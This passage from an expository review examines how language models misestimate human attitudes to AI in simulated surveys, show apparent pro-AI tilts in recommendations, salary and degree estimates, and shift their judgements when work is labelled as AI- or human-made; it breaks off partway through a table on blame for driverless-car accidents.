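A model can have a small average bias and still predict individuals poorly. Claude's bias on general attitudes was +0.070, but its typical error for one person (the root mean square error) was 0.54 points. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues compared the language models with a random forest, a standard statistical method that learns from some people's real answers to predict other people's. For workplace uses, the random forest's predictions had a correlation of 0.54 with the real scores, against 0.29 to 0.37 for the language models. The random forest had the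 advantage of learning from thousands of real answers, but its result shows that the profiles contained more useful information than the language models extracted.

The language models also gave that information the wrong weight, evidently relying too little on people's experience of AI at work and too much on their occupation. Among real people, the best predictor of attitudes to workplace uses was how much AI they already encountered in the management of their own work. In the simulated answers, this predictor ranked second for GPT, fourth for Claude and Gemini, and seventh for Grok. Occupation ranked ninth for real people but third or fourth for every model.

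### Why the two studies disagree

The use of different models cannot fully explain why the two studies' results differ, because both tested Gemini 3 Flash. It overstated the benefits of AI more than any other model when answering as a teacher. When answering as a European worker, it was almost exactly right about general attitudes and 0.331 points too unfavourable about workplace uses. Grok's results show that the choice of model still affects the size of the error, but a fixed pro-AI tilt in Gemini would have raised its scores in both studies.

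The profiles also ranged in length, from one sentence about a teacher to a full page of facts about a worker. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested whether more detail corrects crude stereotypes, using 42 questions from the European Social Survey on subjects such as trust, immigration and well-being in 30 countries. With only gender, age and year of birth in the profile, the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, but adding further facts about the person did not consistently improve it.

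The teacher study is less encouraging about the effect of naming a country, which helped Gemini rank the countries by benefit but did little for the other models. Wang used two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and asked nothing about AI, so the results may not carry over to larger models or to this subject. They still make it doubtful that a richer profile would have corrected the models' excess enthusiasm when they answered as teachers. In the Eurobarometer study, the same rich profiles produced accurate averages on one index and much too low ones on another, so the difference must come from the questions, not the length of the profiles.

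The teacher survey's benefit statements describe AI helping the respondent plan lessons or get through paperwork, while most of the workplace questions describe an employer using AI to select, watch, judge or dismiss people like the respondent. If models exaggerate both how much people like AI as a helper and how much they dislike it as a supervisor, that would explain both results without any general bias for or against AI. A preference for socially approved answers could produce the same pattern, since worry about surveillance at work is a respectable opinion.

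Grok must have been too negative about several uses, probably including milder ones such as scheduling, and not just about automatic dismissal. Its shortfall of 0.686 on an average of eight questions adds up to about 5.5 points per person. One answer can fall by three points at most, and only if people had given it the top score. People presumably rate automatic dismissal low already, so a model has little room to rate it lower. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues report only the overall index, so the contribution of each question is unknown.

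Another possible explanation is the wording of the questions. The teacher survey asks for agreement with ten statements. Agreeing with five of them raises the benefit score, and agreeing with the other five raises the risk score. A model that tends to agree would overstate both, as most of the models did. This tendency would not affect the workplace questions that ask how positively or negatively the person sees each use of AI. However, it can't explain why Claude and Grok scored too low on the index of effects at work, since four of its five questions also ask for agreement. Adding a few statements with the opposite meaning to the teacher survey, such as "AI does not help teachers to plan lessons", would show how much of the models' enthusiasm when answering as teachers comes from a tendency to agree.

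How a prompt presents the scale can matter as much as its wording. Wang found that models ranked countries backwards on some questions when the prompt gave only a range of numbers, and that naming the ends of the scale in words stopped this. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues listed the permitted answers with each question, and their models were accurate on general attitudes, so reading the scale backwards is unlikely to have caused the negative bias.

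A better test would give the same models both questionnaires, vary only the length of the profile, and include a version with no role. Claude, GPT-5.2 and Grok gave nearly the same benefit ratings whichever country they were told to represent, so the role may have little effect on their answers. If their ratings were the same without a role, the error about teachers would come from the models giving their own opinions.

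### Too little disagreement

Simulated teachers hardly disagree with one another, unlike real teachers. Tao and colleagues ran every prompt ten times. When the prompt named no country, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting gave the same answer in all ten runs to at least seven of the ten statements. The ten runs therefore provide little more information than a single simulated teacher would.

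Such uniformity can create a bias by itself. Suppose that on a four-point question about AI, where 4 is the most favourable answer, 10% of people choose 1, 25% choose 2, 45% choose 3 and 20% choose 4, for a mean of 2.75. A model that always gives the most common answer will average 3 and appear 0.25 more favourable to AI than people are. For a less popular use of AI, the shares might be 25%, 35%, 30% and 10%, with a mean of 2.25. The same model will average 2 and appear 0.25 less favourable than people are. Both differences arise because the model always gives the most common answer, not because it has an attitude to AI.

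This mechanism would make people look too enthusiastic about lesson planning and too hostile to monitoring, as in the two studies. It can't be the full explanation, because the standard deviation of GPT's scores on the index of workplace uses was 81% of the real one, and GPT still had a bias of −0.272. Grok's average of 1.69 on that index is also lower than it would be if Grok had answered "2" to everything.

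Pew's simulation of American opinion exaggerated agreement on some subjects other than AI. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that 98% of the simulated respondents thought China gained more than the United States from trade between them. Only 42% of real Americans thought so, although this was still their most common answer. Sometimes the simulated respondents agreed on a view that few real people held. For example, 77% of them thought Canada's influence in the world was getting weaker, compared with 23% of real people.

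The simulated respondents also tended to avoid the ends of a scale. When asked how well "keeps his promises" describes President Trump, 40% of real Americans answered "not at all well", compared with only 3% of simulated ones. If the same happens with questions about AI, simulations would understate how many people are alarmed about it and how many are delighted with it, even if they got the average right.

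Some loss of variation is to be expected when anyone predicts answers from profiles. The variation in a set of answers *Y* from people with characteristics *X* has two parts:

Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) + E[Var(*Y* | *X*)]

The first term is the variation between the average answers of people with different profiles. The second is the variation among people who share a profile, such as two 45-year-old nurses from the same town who disagree about AI. A method that predicts the average answer for each profile leaves out the second term. This is why the random forest's predictions in the Eurobarometer study had only about half the spread of the real scores, even though their averages were almost perfect.

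Language models could in principle do better, since two requests with the same profile can produce different answers. On the three indices, the spread of GPT's answers was 79% to 85% of the spread of people's answers, but Claude's was only 38% to 54%. Too little variation is common but not universal, since Grok's answers on general attitudes varied a third more than people's did. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, does not seem to increase the variation much. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues tried a lower and a higher setting with GPT, Gemini and Grok, and the spread hardly changed.

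Simulated people with the same profile answer too similarly, while different groups often end up too far apart. Claude's answers on effects at work had 54% of the spread of real answers, but the averages of its age groups were more than twice as far apart as those of real age groups. The ratio of these two figures, squared, suggests that age explained roughly 15 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones. A reader of the simulated data would conclude that young and old Europeans are deeply divided over AI at work, when the real difference is modest.

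The same exaggeration appears on subjects unrelated to AI. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with large surveys of American attitudes and of values in 63 countries. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to roughly 67% in the simulated answers. The larger models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) likewise found that Pew's simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the simulation was especially prone to error for Republicans and Black adults.

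Two models can have similar average errors but give very different results on individual questions. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) compared simulations of the same 6,700 Americans by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1. The average error was 11.4 percentage points for Claude and 13.3 for GPT. Yet 100% of GPT's simulated respondents were dissatisfied with how things were going in the country, compared with 70% of Claude's and 69% of the real people. On whether most big issues have clear solutions, GPT's result was almost exactly right and Claude's was 31 points too low. A simulated poll about AI that relies on a single model could be just as inaccurate on any one question, and researchers would need human answers to identify the errors.

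Simple methods that use real data often do at least as well as simulations. One method that Chen and colleagues tested predicts a person's answer by looking up the most common answer among real people with the same demographic characteristics. No model predicted individuals better than the strongest of their simple methods, and on the questions about values in 63 countries every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate. Wang found that the average of neighbouring countries was closer to a country's real level of opinion than any of the simulations. If a country has never surveyed its teachers about AI, the answers of teachers in neighbouring countries may therefore be a better guide than those of a model told to answer as a teacher from that country.

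## AI in recommendations, salary estimates and enrolment estimates

When a model estimates a salary or the number of degrees awarded, researchers can check the answer against official records instead of a human baseline. A single overestimate for an AI job is weak evidence that the model favours AI, because the model may overestimate every salary. Researchers therefore compare how far the model overestimates salaries for AI jobs with how far it overestimates them for similar jobs outside AI. A model that overestimates all salaries by 10% would show no difference. This method works only if the jobs are comparable and the records measure what the model was asked to estimate.

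Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, ran two experiments of this kind, on salaries and on university degrees, and a third on recommendations, for which there are no records. They tested 11 models. Seven are open-weight (anyone can download and run them), and four are closed: GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. Each model answered each prompt once and was set to always choose the most likely next word. In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, they used older models and tested the models' internal representations instead of running the experiment on degrees.

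### What the models recommend

Trabelsi and colleagues wrote 20 questions, five each about investments, study, careers and startups, and worded each question five ways. A typical prompt is "What are the top 5 fields to study right now?" None of the 100 prompts mentions AI. They counted a list as including AI if any of its five items contained a term such as artificial intelligence, machine learning, neural network or prompt engineering, or a compound beginning with "AI".

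| Area | Lists that include AI | Mean rank when included |
|---|---|---|
| Startups | 99.27% | 1.020 |
| Study | 98.55% | 1.074 |
| Careers | 61.45% | 1.735 |
| Investment | 41.45% | 1.317 |
| All 1,100 lists | 75.18% | 1.230 |

An item placed at random in a list of five would have a mean rank of 3, so AI's mean of 1.230 is very close to the top. It implies that AI came first in at least 58% of all lists, counting those that left it out in the total.

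These figures measure how prominent AI is in the models' advice, not whether it appears more often than it deserves. A careful human adviser might also put AI first among startup sectors in 2026, and the study has no lists from human advisers for comparison. The January version argued that the models' investment advice conflicted with expert opinion, because the International Monetary Fund treats AI much more cautiously. But someone can warn that AI shares may be overpriced and still count AI among the five leading investment themes.

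The wording of the prompts also encourages AI as an answer. Every prompt asks for something "top", "best", "leading", "strongest" or "most promising" and adds a phrase such as "right now" or "these days". A model could reasonably read this as asking what is in fashion. Trabelsi and colleagues checked the wording by leaving out one of the five versions at a time, and the share of lists with AI stayed between 72.05% and 76.70%. This doesn't answer the objection, because all five versions ask about the present. The check also understates the effect of the wording. If the overall share fell to 72.05% without one version, AI must have appeared in about 88% of that version's lists. By the same arithmetic, it appeared in about 69% of lists from the version with the lowest share.

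The choice of questions matters even more. Two of the five investment questions ask for sectors or themes, where AI is an obvious candidate. The other three ask for asset classes, portfolio strategies and long-term investments, where bonds or index funds are more natural answers. A model that always named AI for the first two questions and never for the others would include it in 40% of its investment lists, almost exactly the published average. Three of the startup questions ask for ideas for software, products or subscription software. An "AI-powered" invoicing tool counts as AI there, although it is an accounting product with an AI feature.

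A fairer test would drop the phrases about the present, describe a person with particular interests and circumstances, and give human careers advisers the same case. If models still recommended AI far more often than the advisers did, the difference would at least need explaining. For now, the results show that someone who asks these models what to study, and says nothing else, will almost always get AI at or near the top of the list.

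### Salary estimates for AI jobs

The salary records come from the H-1B visa programme, under which US employers hire skilled foreign workers. The employer must first file a Labor Condition Application, which gives the job title, an official occupation code, the place of work and wage details. The data are public, and the Office of Foreign Labor Certification's *OFLC Releases Public Disclosure Data and Selected Program Statistics for Q4* (2025) describes them as drawn from employers' applications, so they are not payroll records. Trabelsi and colleagues used certified applications for full-time jobs from the fiscal years 2023 to 2025.

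The researchers first had one of the 11 models, Qwen3.6-27B, score every job title from 0 to 100 for how clearly it indicated AI work. They counted titles that scored at least 70 as AI and those that scored at most 30 as non-AI, and discarded the rest. "Data Scientist" alone did not count as an AI title, but it did with "AI" or "machine learning" added. A human expert who saw only the titles agreed with the model on 190 out of 200.

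The researchers then matched AI jobs with non-AI jobs by grouping those that had the same fiscal year, occupation code, state, industry code and official wage level (one of four grades that reflect experience, education and responsibility). They drew equal numbers of AI and non-AI jobs from each group, which gave 2,004 records in 655 groups. The models received each job's title, occupation, city, state, industry code, number of positions and year, and had to reply with a single yearly salary in dollars.

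For each estimate,

signed percentage error = (estimated salary − recorded wage) / recorded wage × 100

Across all the models, salary estimates were on average 11.03% above the recorded wage for AI jobs and 3.51% above it for the matched jobs. The difference is 7.52 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.24 to 8.81.

The difference was positive for all 11 models. Qwen3.6-27B both labelled the titles and estimated the salaries, but the difference does not depend on this, since leaving out that model's estimates raises the figure slightly, to 7.71. Giving every group equal weight raises it to 8.51.

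Matched jobs can still differ in ways the codes miss. For example, one California job may be in San Francisco and another in Fresno. Trabelsi and colleagues therefore ran a second test on the 495 groups that contained exactly one AI job and one other job. The models estimated each job's salary twice, once with the AI title and once with the other title, keeping the city, occupation and all other details the same. Changing to the AI title raised the estimate by 10.17% on average (95% interval 8.99% to 11.35%).

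Part of that rise may be justified, because the AI jobs in these pairs also had higher recorded wages, by 2.66%. Percentage increases multiply, so the correction is a division:

1.1017 / 1.0266 = 1.073

Relative to the records, the AI title raised the estimates by about 7.3% too much. The test compares whole job titles, such as "Machine Learning Engineer" and "Software Developer", which can imply different skills as well as different subjects. Trabelsi and colleagues therefore say that it does not isolate the effect of the word "AI" or establish what the job would really pay under the other title.

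### Whether the prevailing wage can show a premium for AI

A more serious problem is that the models had to estimate a salary, but the benchmark figure is the prevailing wage, according to the paper's appendix. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Prevailing Wages* defines this as the average wage paid to similarly employed workers in a specific occupation in the area where the job is. An H-1B employer must pay either that average or what it pays its own workers with similar skills and qualifications, whichever is higher. The prevailing wage is therefore a legal minimum, and the worker may earn much more.

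This would not matter if AI jobs and other jobs paid the same percentage above the minimum. But suppose two matched jobs both have a prevailing wage of $120,000, while the ordinary software job pays $124,200 and the AI job pays $133,200. A model that estimated both salaries exactly would have errors of +3.5% and +11.0% by the study's measure. The errors in this invented example match the published averages almost exactly, although the model has no bias.

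Official wages probably can't rule this out, because the rules make them unlikely to differ within a matched pair when employers pay extra for AI skills. *What is the first LCA requirement, regarding wages?*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), sets the prevailing wage at the mean for workers with "substantially comparable jobs" in the same occupational classification and area. Government wage data are organised by occupation code, area and wage level, not by job title. If machine-learning engineers and other software developers share a code, any extra pay for the engineers raises the average for everyone under that code.

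A job's title can influence which code and level it gets. The department's *Prevailing Wage Determination Policy Guidance* (2009) tells officials to look up the job title first, although the code should not be "based solely on the title", and it treats words such as "senior" or "lead" as signs of a higher level. But Trabelsi and colleagues matched jobs on both code and level, which removed these two ways a better title could raise the official wage. Employers may also take the prevailing wage from a private survey, and a survey limited to machine-learning specialists could record what those specialists earn. When the wage comes from the standard government data, jobs with the same code, level, area and date have the same prevailing wage, whatever their titles.

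The recorded 2.66% premium must then come largely from something other than the title, unless many employers used private surveys. It may reflect differences in location, because the researchers matched by state and the government sets wages for smaller areas. It may also reflect differences in timing. The department publishes new wage data every July, as its *OFLC Issues Technical Release Notes for the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* (2025) shows, but the federal fiscal year begins in October, so two applications from the same fiscal year can use different data.

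This undermines the correction from 10.17% to 7.3%. The models estimated the same job under two titles with the city and year fixed, so a premium caused by location or timing should not be subtracted. The amount to subtract is how much more employers in the same city pay for an AI title than for another title with the same code and level. The models' excess would be the full 10.17% if that difference were zero, and there would be no excess if it were about 10%. The prevailing wage cannot show which is closer to the truth.

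The government has treated the official levels as an imperfect guide to pay. In 2020 the department's *Strengthening Wage Protections for the Temporary and Permanent Employment of Certain Aliens* changed how those levels were calculated to "better reflect the actual wages" of comparable US workers, but a court later set the rule aside.

Trabelsi and colleagues could settle much of this with data they already have. The applications also give the wage the employer says it will pay, and the researchers kept only records with a single figure rather than a range. Using that wage as the benchmark would compare the models' estimates with something much closer to a salary. It would still leave out part of some people's earnings, because the federal regulation counts stock options as benefits. If writing about AI jobs quotes total pay including shares more often than writing about other jobs does,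 models might overestimate AI salaries by giving total pay instead of salary.

The salary experiment shows that an AI title raises the models' estimates by about a tenth when the rest of the prompt stays the same. Job applicants who use these estimates in negotiations should know this. Whether the higher figure is a mistake depends on what employers pay.

### Estimates of degrees awarded

The education experiment avoids the prevailing-wage problem because the records count what the models estimated. Trabelsi and colleagues asked how many degrees or other credentials a program awarded in a given year, so the figures cover people who finished a course rather than those who enrolled. The data come from a federal database of US colleges and universities.

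A "program-year" is one credential in one subject at one institution in one year, such as a college's master's degrees in AI in 2023. The sample has 608 program-years from 2022 to 2024. Half are in the official category "Artificial Intelligence" and half are in 15 neighbouring categories, including computer science, information technology and cybersecurity. The researchers matched the two halves on year, award level, the institution's type, size and region, whether the database had a record for the previous year, and roughly how many awards that record showed. The prompt given to the models included the previous year's number of awards and whether a record existed for that year.

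In 209 of the 608 cases the true number was zero. An ordinary percentage error divides by the true number, which is impossible when that number is zero, so the researchers added one to both the estimate and the count and took a logarithm:

error = log((1 + estimated awards) / (1 + actual awards))

A correct estimate gives log(1), which is zero. The logarithm also treats over- and underestimates evenly, since an estimate that makes the ratio 2 and one that makes it ½ have errors of the same size with opposite signs. After averaging the errors across models, the researchers compared AI programs with others in the same matched group, with a further adjustment for the exact number of awards in the previous year. If the remaining difference between the average logarithms is *β*, the relative overestimation is

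100 × (e^*β* − 1)

The result was 28.47%, with a 95% interval from 12.80% to 46.32%. This percentage is relative to comparison programs and applies to the number of graduates plus one, so it is not the same as estimating 28% more graduates. If a model is exactly right about a comparison program, it would estimate about 12 graduates for an AI program that has nine, since 10 × 1.2847 − 1 = 11.8. For an AI program with no graduates, it would estimate less than a third of one graduate on average.

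Small programs strongly influence this measure. A model that estimates 3 when the true number is 0 has a ratio of 4, while one that estimates 103 when the true number is 100 has a ratio of 1.03, although both are wrong by three people. A third of the true counts are zero, so the result depends heavily on whether models estimate zero for programs that have not yet produced any graduates.

AI programs are more often new, which makes the comparison harder. Among programs eligible for the sample, 72.70% of those in AI had a database record for the previous year, compared with 93.09% of those in other fields. Matching programs on whether they had this record solves only part of the problem, because a missing record may mean that an AI degree has just opened and its first students are still enrolled, while in an older subject it could mean that a college has revived or reclassified an existing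 course. The prompt did not give the models enough information to distinguish these cases.

When Trabelsi and colleagues kept only the 462 program-years that had an earlier record, the relative overestimation fell from 28.47% to 14.57%, with an interval (0.28% to 30.89%) that only just excludes zero. This drop implies an overestimation of roughly 85% among the 146 cases without an earlier record. Less than a quarter of the sample therefore contributed more than half of the overall effect.

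Other checks suggest the remaining difference is real, though the estimates are imprecise. The figure was 38.94% when the researchers compared AI programs only with computer science, so unusual comparison subjects such as web management did not create the effect. It was 32.56% when they compared programs within the same institutions, but only 116 program-years qualified and the interval ran from 0.22% to 75.34%. The yearly estimates were 17.65% for 2022, 7.69% for 2023 and 54.49% for 2024, and only the 2024 estimate was statistically significant.

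One possible explanation is that models get the timing wrong. A model may have learned that interest in AI courses surged after 2022 and overestimate the number of AI graduates by assuming that it surged at once, when a bachelor's degree usually takes four years. Researchers could test this by asking about enrolment as well as graduation, and by including new programs in another growing subject unrelated to AI. If models overestimated those programs by as much, the cause would be novelty or growth rather than AI.

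### Whether the same models stand out each time

If models have a general preference for AI, it should appear in all three experiments. The models that recommend AI most often should also tend to overestimate AI salaries and enrolment in AI degrees the most. Readers can check this using the published results for each model.

| Model | Lists that include AI | Salaries: extra error for AI jobs (points) | Degrees: relative overestimation for AI |
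|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 86% | +5.8 | +22.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85% | +7.4 | +11.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82% | +4.6 | +13.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81% | +5.9 | +9.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 81% | +5.6 | +7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79% | +8.0 | +91.7% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 73% | +8.8 | +73.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71% | +18.9 | +25.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | +4.6 | +54.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 65% | +8.1 | +8.7% |
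| Granite-4.1-30B | 57% | +5.0 | +22.8% |

The models rank very differently in each column. The rank correlation is −0.16 between recommendations and salaries, −0.26 between recommendations and degrees, and +0.20 between salaries and degrees. With only 11 models, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero, and a moderate relationship could go unnoticed. Still, the table doesn't suggest that some models favour AI in general more than others do. DeepSeek has by far the largest salary difference but recommends AI less often than average, and Llama has one of the smallest salary differences but the third-largest overestimate of degrees.

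All the salary and degree figures are positive, so something pushes the models in the same direction. It could be a shared attitude to AI, but the objections above would also affect every model, because the prevailing wages and new programs were the same for all of them. For degrees, Claude and Mistral also account for much of the size of the effect. Without them, the overall figure is 18.84%. The individual intervals for five of the 11 models include zero.

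The January version reported a clear difference between closed and open-weight models. Closed models included AI in 88% of their lists, against 75% for open-weight models, and their extra error for AI salaries was 10.29 points, against 4.24. In the current version, closed models average 78% for recommendations and 7.0 points for salaries, and open-weight models average 74% and 7.8 points. Both the models and the matching method changed between versions, so it is unclear whether closed models came to favour AI less or the earlier difference was due to the particular models and jobs in the sample.

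## How models judge advisers, decisions and writing labelled as AI

In label experiments, researchers attribute the same piece of writing, set of predictions or traffic accident to a person in some runs and to an AI in others, then compare the scores. The AI label need not be true, because the experiments measure only its effect on the judge. Trabelsi and colleagues used the same method in one of their salary tests, where they changed only a job's title.

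### The label effect

The measure is again a subtraction:

label effect = mean score under the AI label − mean score under the human label

Suppose a model gives a short story 7.0 out of 10 when it is labelled as written by a human and 6.4 when it is labelled as written by an AI. The label effect is 6.4 − 7.0 = −0.6, a penalty for AI. If a high score is unfavourable, as with blame for an accident, a positive effect is a penalty for AI.

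Asking a model to judge the same story under human and AI labels tests favour towards AI as a category more directly than an opinion survey does. If a model rates AI more favourably than people do in a survey, the gap may only mean that the people are wrong about AI. In a label experiment, an unbiased judge should give the story the same rating under both labels, so researchers can detect a bias without a human baseline. They need people's answers only to find out whether people have the same bias.

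A label should have no effect on a score only if the judge can see everything relevant to that score. Someone who has to trust a diagnosis without seeing the scan may reasonably consider who made it, because the label is then evidence of how reliable the diagnosis is.

The choice of human label also affects ratings. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 short statements on social and political topics, and varied the stated source. All four models agreed less when the source was "a person from China" than when it was "a person". DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with statements attributed to a person from China was 6.18 points out of 100 lower than with the same statements without a source. An AI label could therefore look favourable only because researchers compared it with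 a human label that models rate poorly.

### Literary style

The French writer Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) retells one trivial episode on a bus in 99 styles. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 of these versions from Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a version in Cockney dialect and a science-fiction version. They had GPT-4 rewrite the episode in the same 30 styles. Judges read the two versions written in a given style and chose the one that matched the style better.

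One group of judges saw no labels, a second saw correct labels ("Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4"), and a third saw the same labels swapped. The judges were 556 people, who made five comparisons each, and 13 models from 2025 or earlier, which made every comparison three times. In a follow-up, 14 models judged Queneau's versions against rewrites by all 14. The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI-written text. The label effect is that share under correct labels minus the share under swapped ones.

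| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Label effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | −13.7 |
| 13 models, GPT-4's texts | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | −34.3 |
| 14 models, texts by all 14 | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | −25.8 |

The 13 models showed no preference between the texts by Queneau and GPT-4 when they were unlabelled, but marked down whichever text was labelled as AI. This effect was 2.5 times as large as among people. The 3,488 answers come from only 13 models, but every model favoured the text labelled as human, and more strongly than people did on average.

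A swap changes the labels on both texts, so the −34.3 points combine a loss for the text that receives the AI label with a gain for the other text. An experiment that scored one text at a time might well find a smaller effect.

The human label named a celebrated author, while the AI label used "generated", which sounds less flattering than "written". Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test on the models with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with "written by an award-winning AI" against "written by a human". The bias was similar in size both times. They did not repeat the test with people, but a famous name probably increased people's bias if it changed it at all, so plain labels would be unlikely to close the gap between people and models. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the human participants had a university degree and most read fiction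 regularly, so the general public might react to the labels differently.

The models chose GPT-4's Cockney version in 23% of runs when it was labelled as AI-written and in 90% when it was labelled as human-written. In the follow-up, swapping the labels reversed the choice in 32.5% of 5,846 paired judgements. The standards the models used to explain their choices also changed with the labels. They praised the phonetic spelling in Wright's version as authentic when it was labelled as human-written, but Claude Sonnet 4 called the same version "nearly incomprehensible" when it was labelled as AI-written. The models wrote their explanations after choosing, so these show how a model defends a choice but not necessarily how it made it.

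One of the 30 styles banned the letter "e", a rule anyone can check. Wright's version obeys it and GPT-4's breaks it nine times. The models still chose GPT-4's version in 64% of runs when it carried the human label, against 29% when it carried the AI label. People chose it less often under the human label (18%) than under the AI label (39%), but each group had just over 30 people, so this difference could be due to chance. Language models are known to be poor at counting letters, so they may have missed the mistakes and relied on the label instead.

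*Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that cues about the source biased people more than they biased models in judgements of faulty arguments.

### Help from AI and work by AI

A newer experiment suggests that the penalty depends on how much of the work the AI did. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to the 2027 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and replaced only the required statement of how the authors had used AI. Six AI reviewers rated the papers in October and November 2026. Five were language models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, and the sixth was Jev, a system that returns probabilities instead of text.

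Statements that AI had polished the writing, written code or helped with the research did not significantly change ratings compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI. A statement that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the text significantly lowered the ratings from Jev, Sonnet and Argon. When the statement attributed the whole paper to AI, all six reviewers gave lower ratings on average.

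The penalty for papers labelled as entirely by AI is hard to interpret, because the label also mentioned no human check. A reviewer with no bias against AI might reasonably doubt a paper that no person had checked. The labels for the AI-assisted versions and the agent version all ended with "The authors take responsibility for the content", and the agent label also said that the authors had reviewed each step. The agent version is therefore better evidence of a penalty for AI itself, though only three of the six reviewers showed a significant penalty. Even with that version, the reviewers could not inspect the experiments, so the label gave them some information about the paper's reliability.

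Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which one AI reviewer rates every paper and the top-rated 27.4% are accepted. They then added the agent statement to one accepted paper at a time. For the reviewers that showed a significant penalty, this led to 8 to 18 more rejections per 100 papers than a second review alone would have caused.

Earlier research reviewed by Leysen and colleagues suggests that people also react less to help from AI than to work done entirely by AI. *LLM or Human?* (2026) found that readers who knew a language model had helped with research abstracts trusted them more than readers who were told nothing about authorship. Those who were told nothing often suspected AI anyway, so the result shows a benefit from openness, not a preference for AI over human authors.

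### Trust in advisers and bets on them

*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) compares the trust that models express in algorithms with the models' willingness to rely on them. The researchers adapted two well-known experiments on people and ran them in mid-2024 on eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

In the trust test, each model rated how much it would trust a human expert and an algorithm with 27 tasks, from 1 (no trust) to 100 (high trust). The tasks ranged from estimating air traffic to recommending music. Every model trusted the experts more on average. The label effect ranged from −5.14 for Claude 3 Sonnet to −30.68 for Llama-3-70B. Five of the eight models favoured the expert on every task, whereas people in the original study favoured the expert on 77% of the tasks.

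The prompts compared a specialist, such as a cardiologist, with a plain "algorithm", which seems unfair to the algorithm. Calling it an "expert algorithm" narrowed the gap but did not remove it, and calling it an "LLM agent" widened it. The prompts also gave no information about how well either adviser performed, so preferring the cardiologist may have been sensible. In this respect, the trust test is more like an opinion survey than a label experiment.

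The betting test controlled for the advisers' performance. The model saw ten past predictions by a human expert, ten by an algorithm, and the actual outcomes. One adviser was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the algorithm was the more accurate one in half of the runs. The model then had to bet an imaginary $100 on one of them for the next prediction. A model that relied only on the records would have bet on the algorithm half of the time.

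The models preferred the algorithm to the human adviser on all six tasks. For predicting students' performance, they bet on it 69.9% of the time. The preference was weakest for heart disease, where they chose the algorithm 52.8% of the time, the cardiologist 34.6%, and neither in the rest. When Bo and colleagues described both advisers as algorithms, the models showed no consistent preference between them, so the word "algorithm" and the human job title must have caused the difference.

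A statistical model in the paper makes the cost of this preference visible. Its coefficients imply the following chances that a language model bets on the better adviser in a typical task:

| Models | Algorithm is better | Human expert is better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, 2024 | 78% | 31% |
| Larger models, 2024 | 97% | 68% |
| Smaller models, January 2026 | 98% | 93% |
| Larger models, January 2026 | over 99% | 96% |

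In 2024 the smaller models usually bet on the algorithm even when its record was no better than chance and the expert had been right nine times out of ten. Some initial confidence in algorithms may be justified for these predictions, but not enough to outweigh that difference in accuracy.

The models gave opposite answers on the six tasks that the tests share. A typical model favoured the human 2.6 times as often in its trust ratings as in its bets. The trust ratings resemble people's, but the bets do not, since people in the original betting experiment avoided the algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. The models may not have contradicted themselves, because only the betting test showed them a track record. But a researcher who ran just one of the tests would have reported a clear bias, and the other test would have shown the opposite bias.

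Most of this had disappeared by January 2026, when Bo and colleagues repeated both tests with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' bets still slightly favoured the algorithm, but the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). In the trust test, five models showed no significant average difference in trust between algorithms and experts, while GPT-5 trusted algorithms more. All six rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would predict. The average differences could still be near zero if the models rated the algorithm slightly higher on many tasks and the expert much higher on fewer tasks, mostly matters of taste.

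People can also trust AI advisers more than human ones without being more influenced by them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated language models as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human advisers, yet neither kind of advice changed how much they donated. The study did not isolate the effect of the AI label, because the models also shared more facts and gave reasons more often than the human advisers.

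### Driverless cars

People tend to judge a machine more harshly than a person who causes the same harm. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do the same. In 2023, the researchers, from Zhejiang University, the National University of Singapore and Oxford, gave both models reports of road accidents that were identical except for whether a person or an automated system was driving. Each chat session included only one version, so the models could not compare the two drivers directly.

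One accident came from an earlier Chinese study, in which a partly automated car kills a pedestrian. Because the models might have read about that study, Chu and colleagues also wrote a new case. A supermarket delivery vehicle swerves to avoid another vehicle that suddenly changes lane, and kills a pedestrian on the pavement. The judges rated blame from 1 to 10:

| Accident and judges | Human driver | Machine and its maker | Extra blame for the machine |
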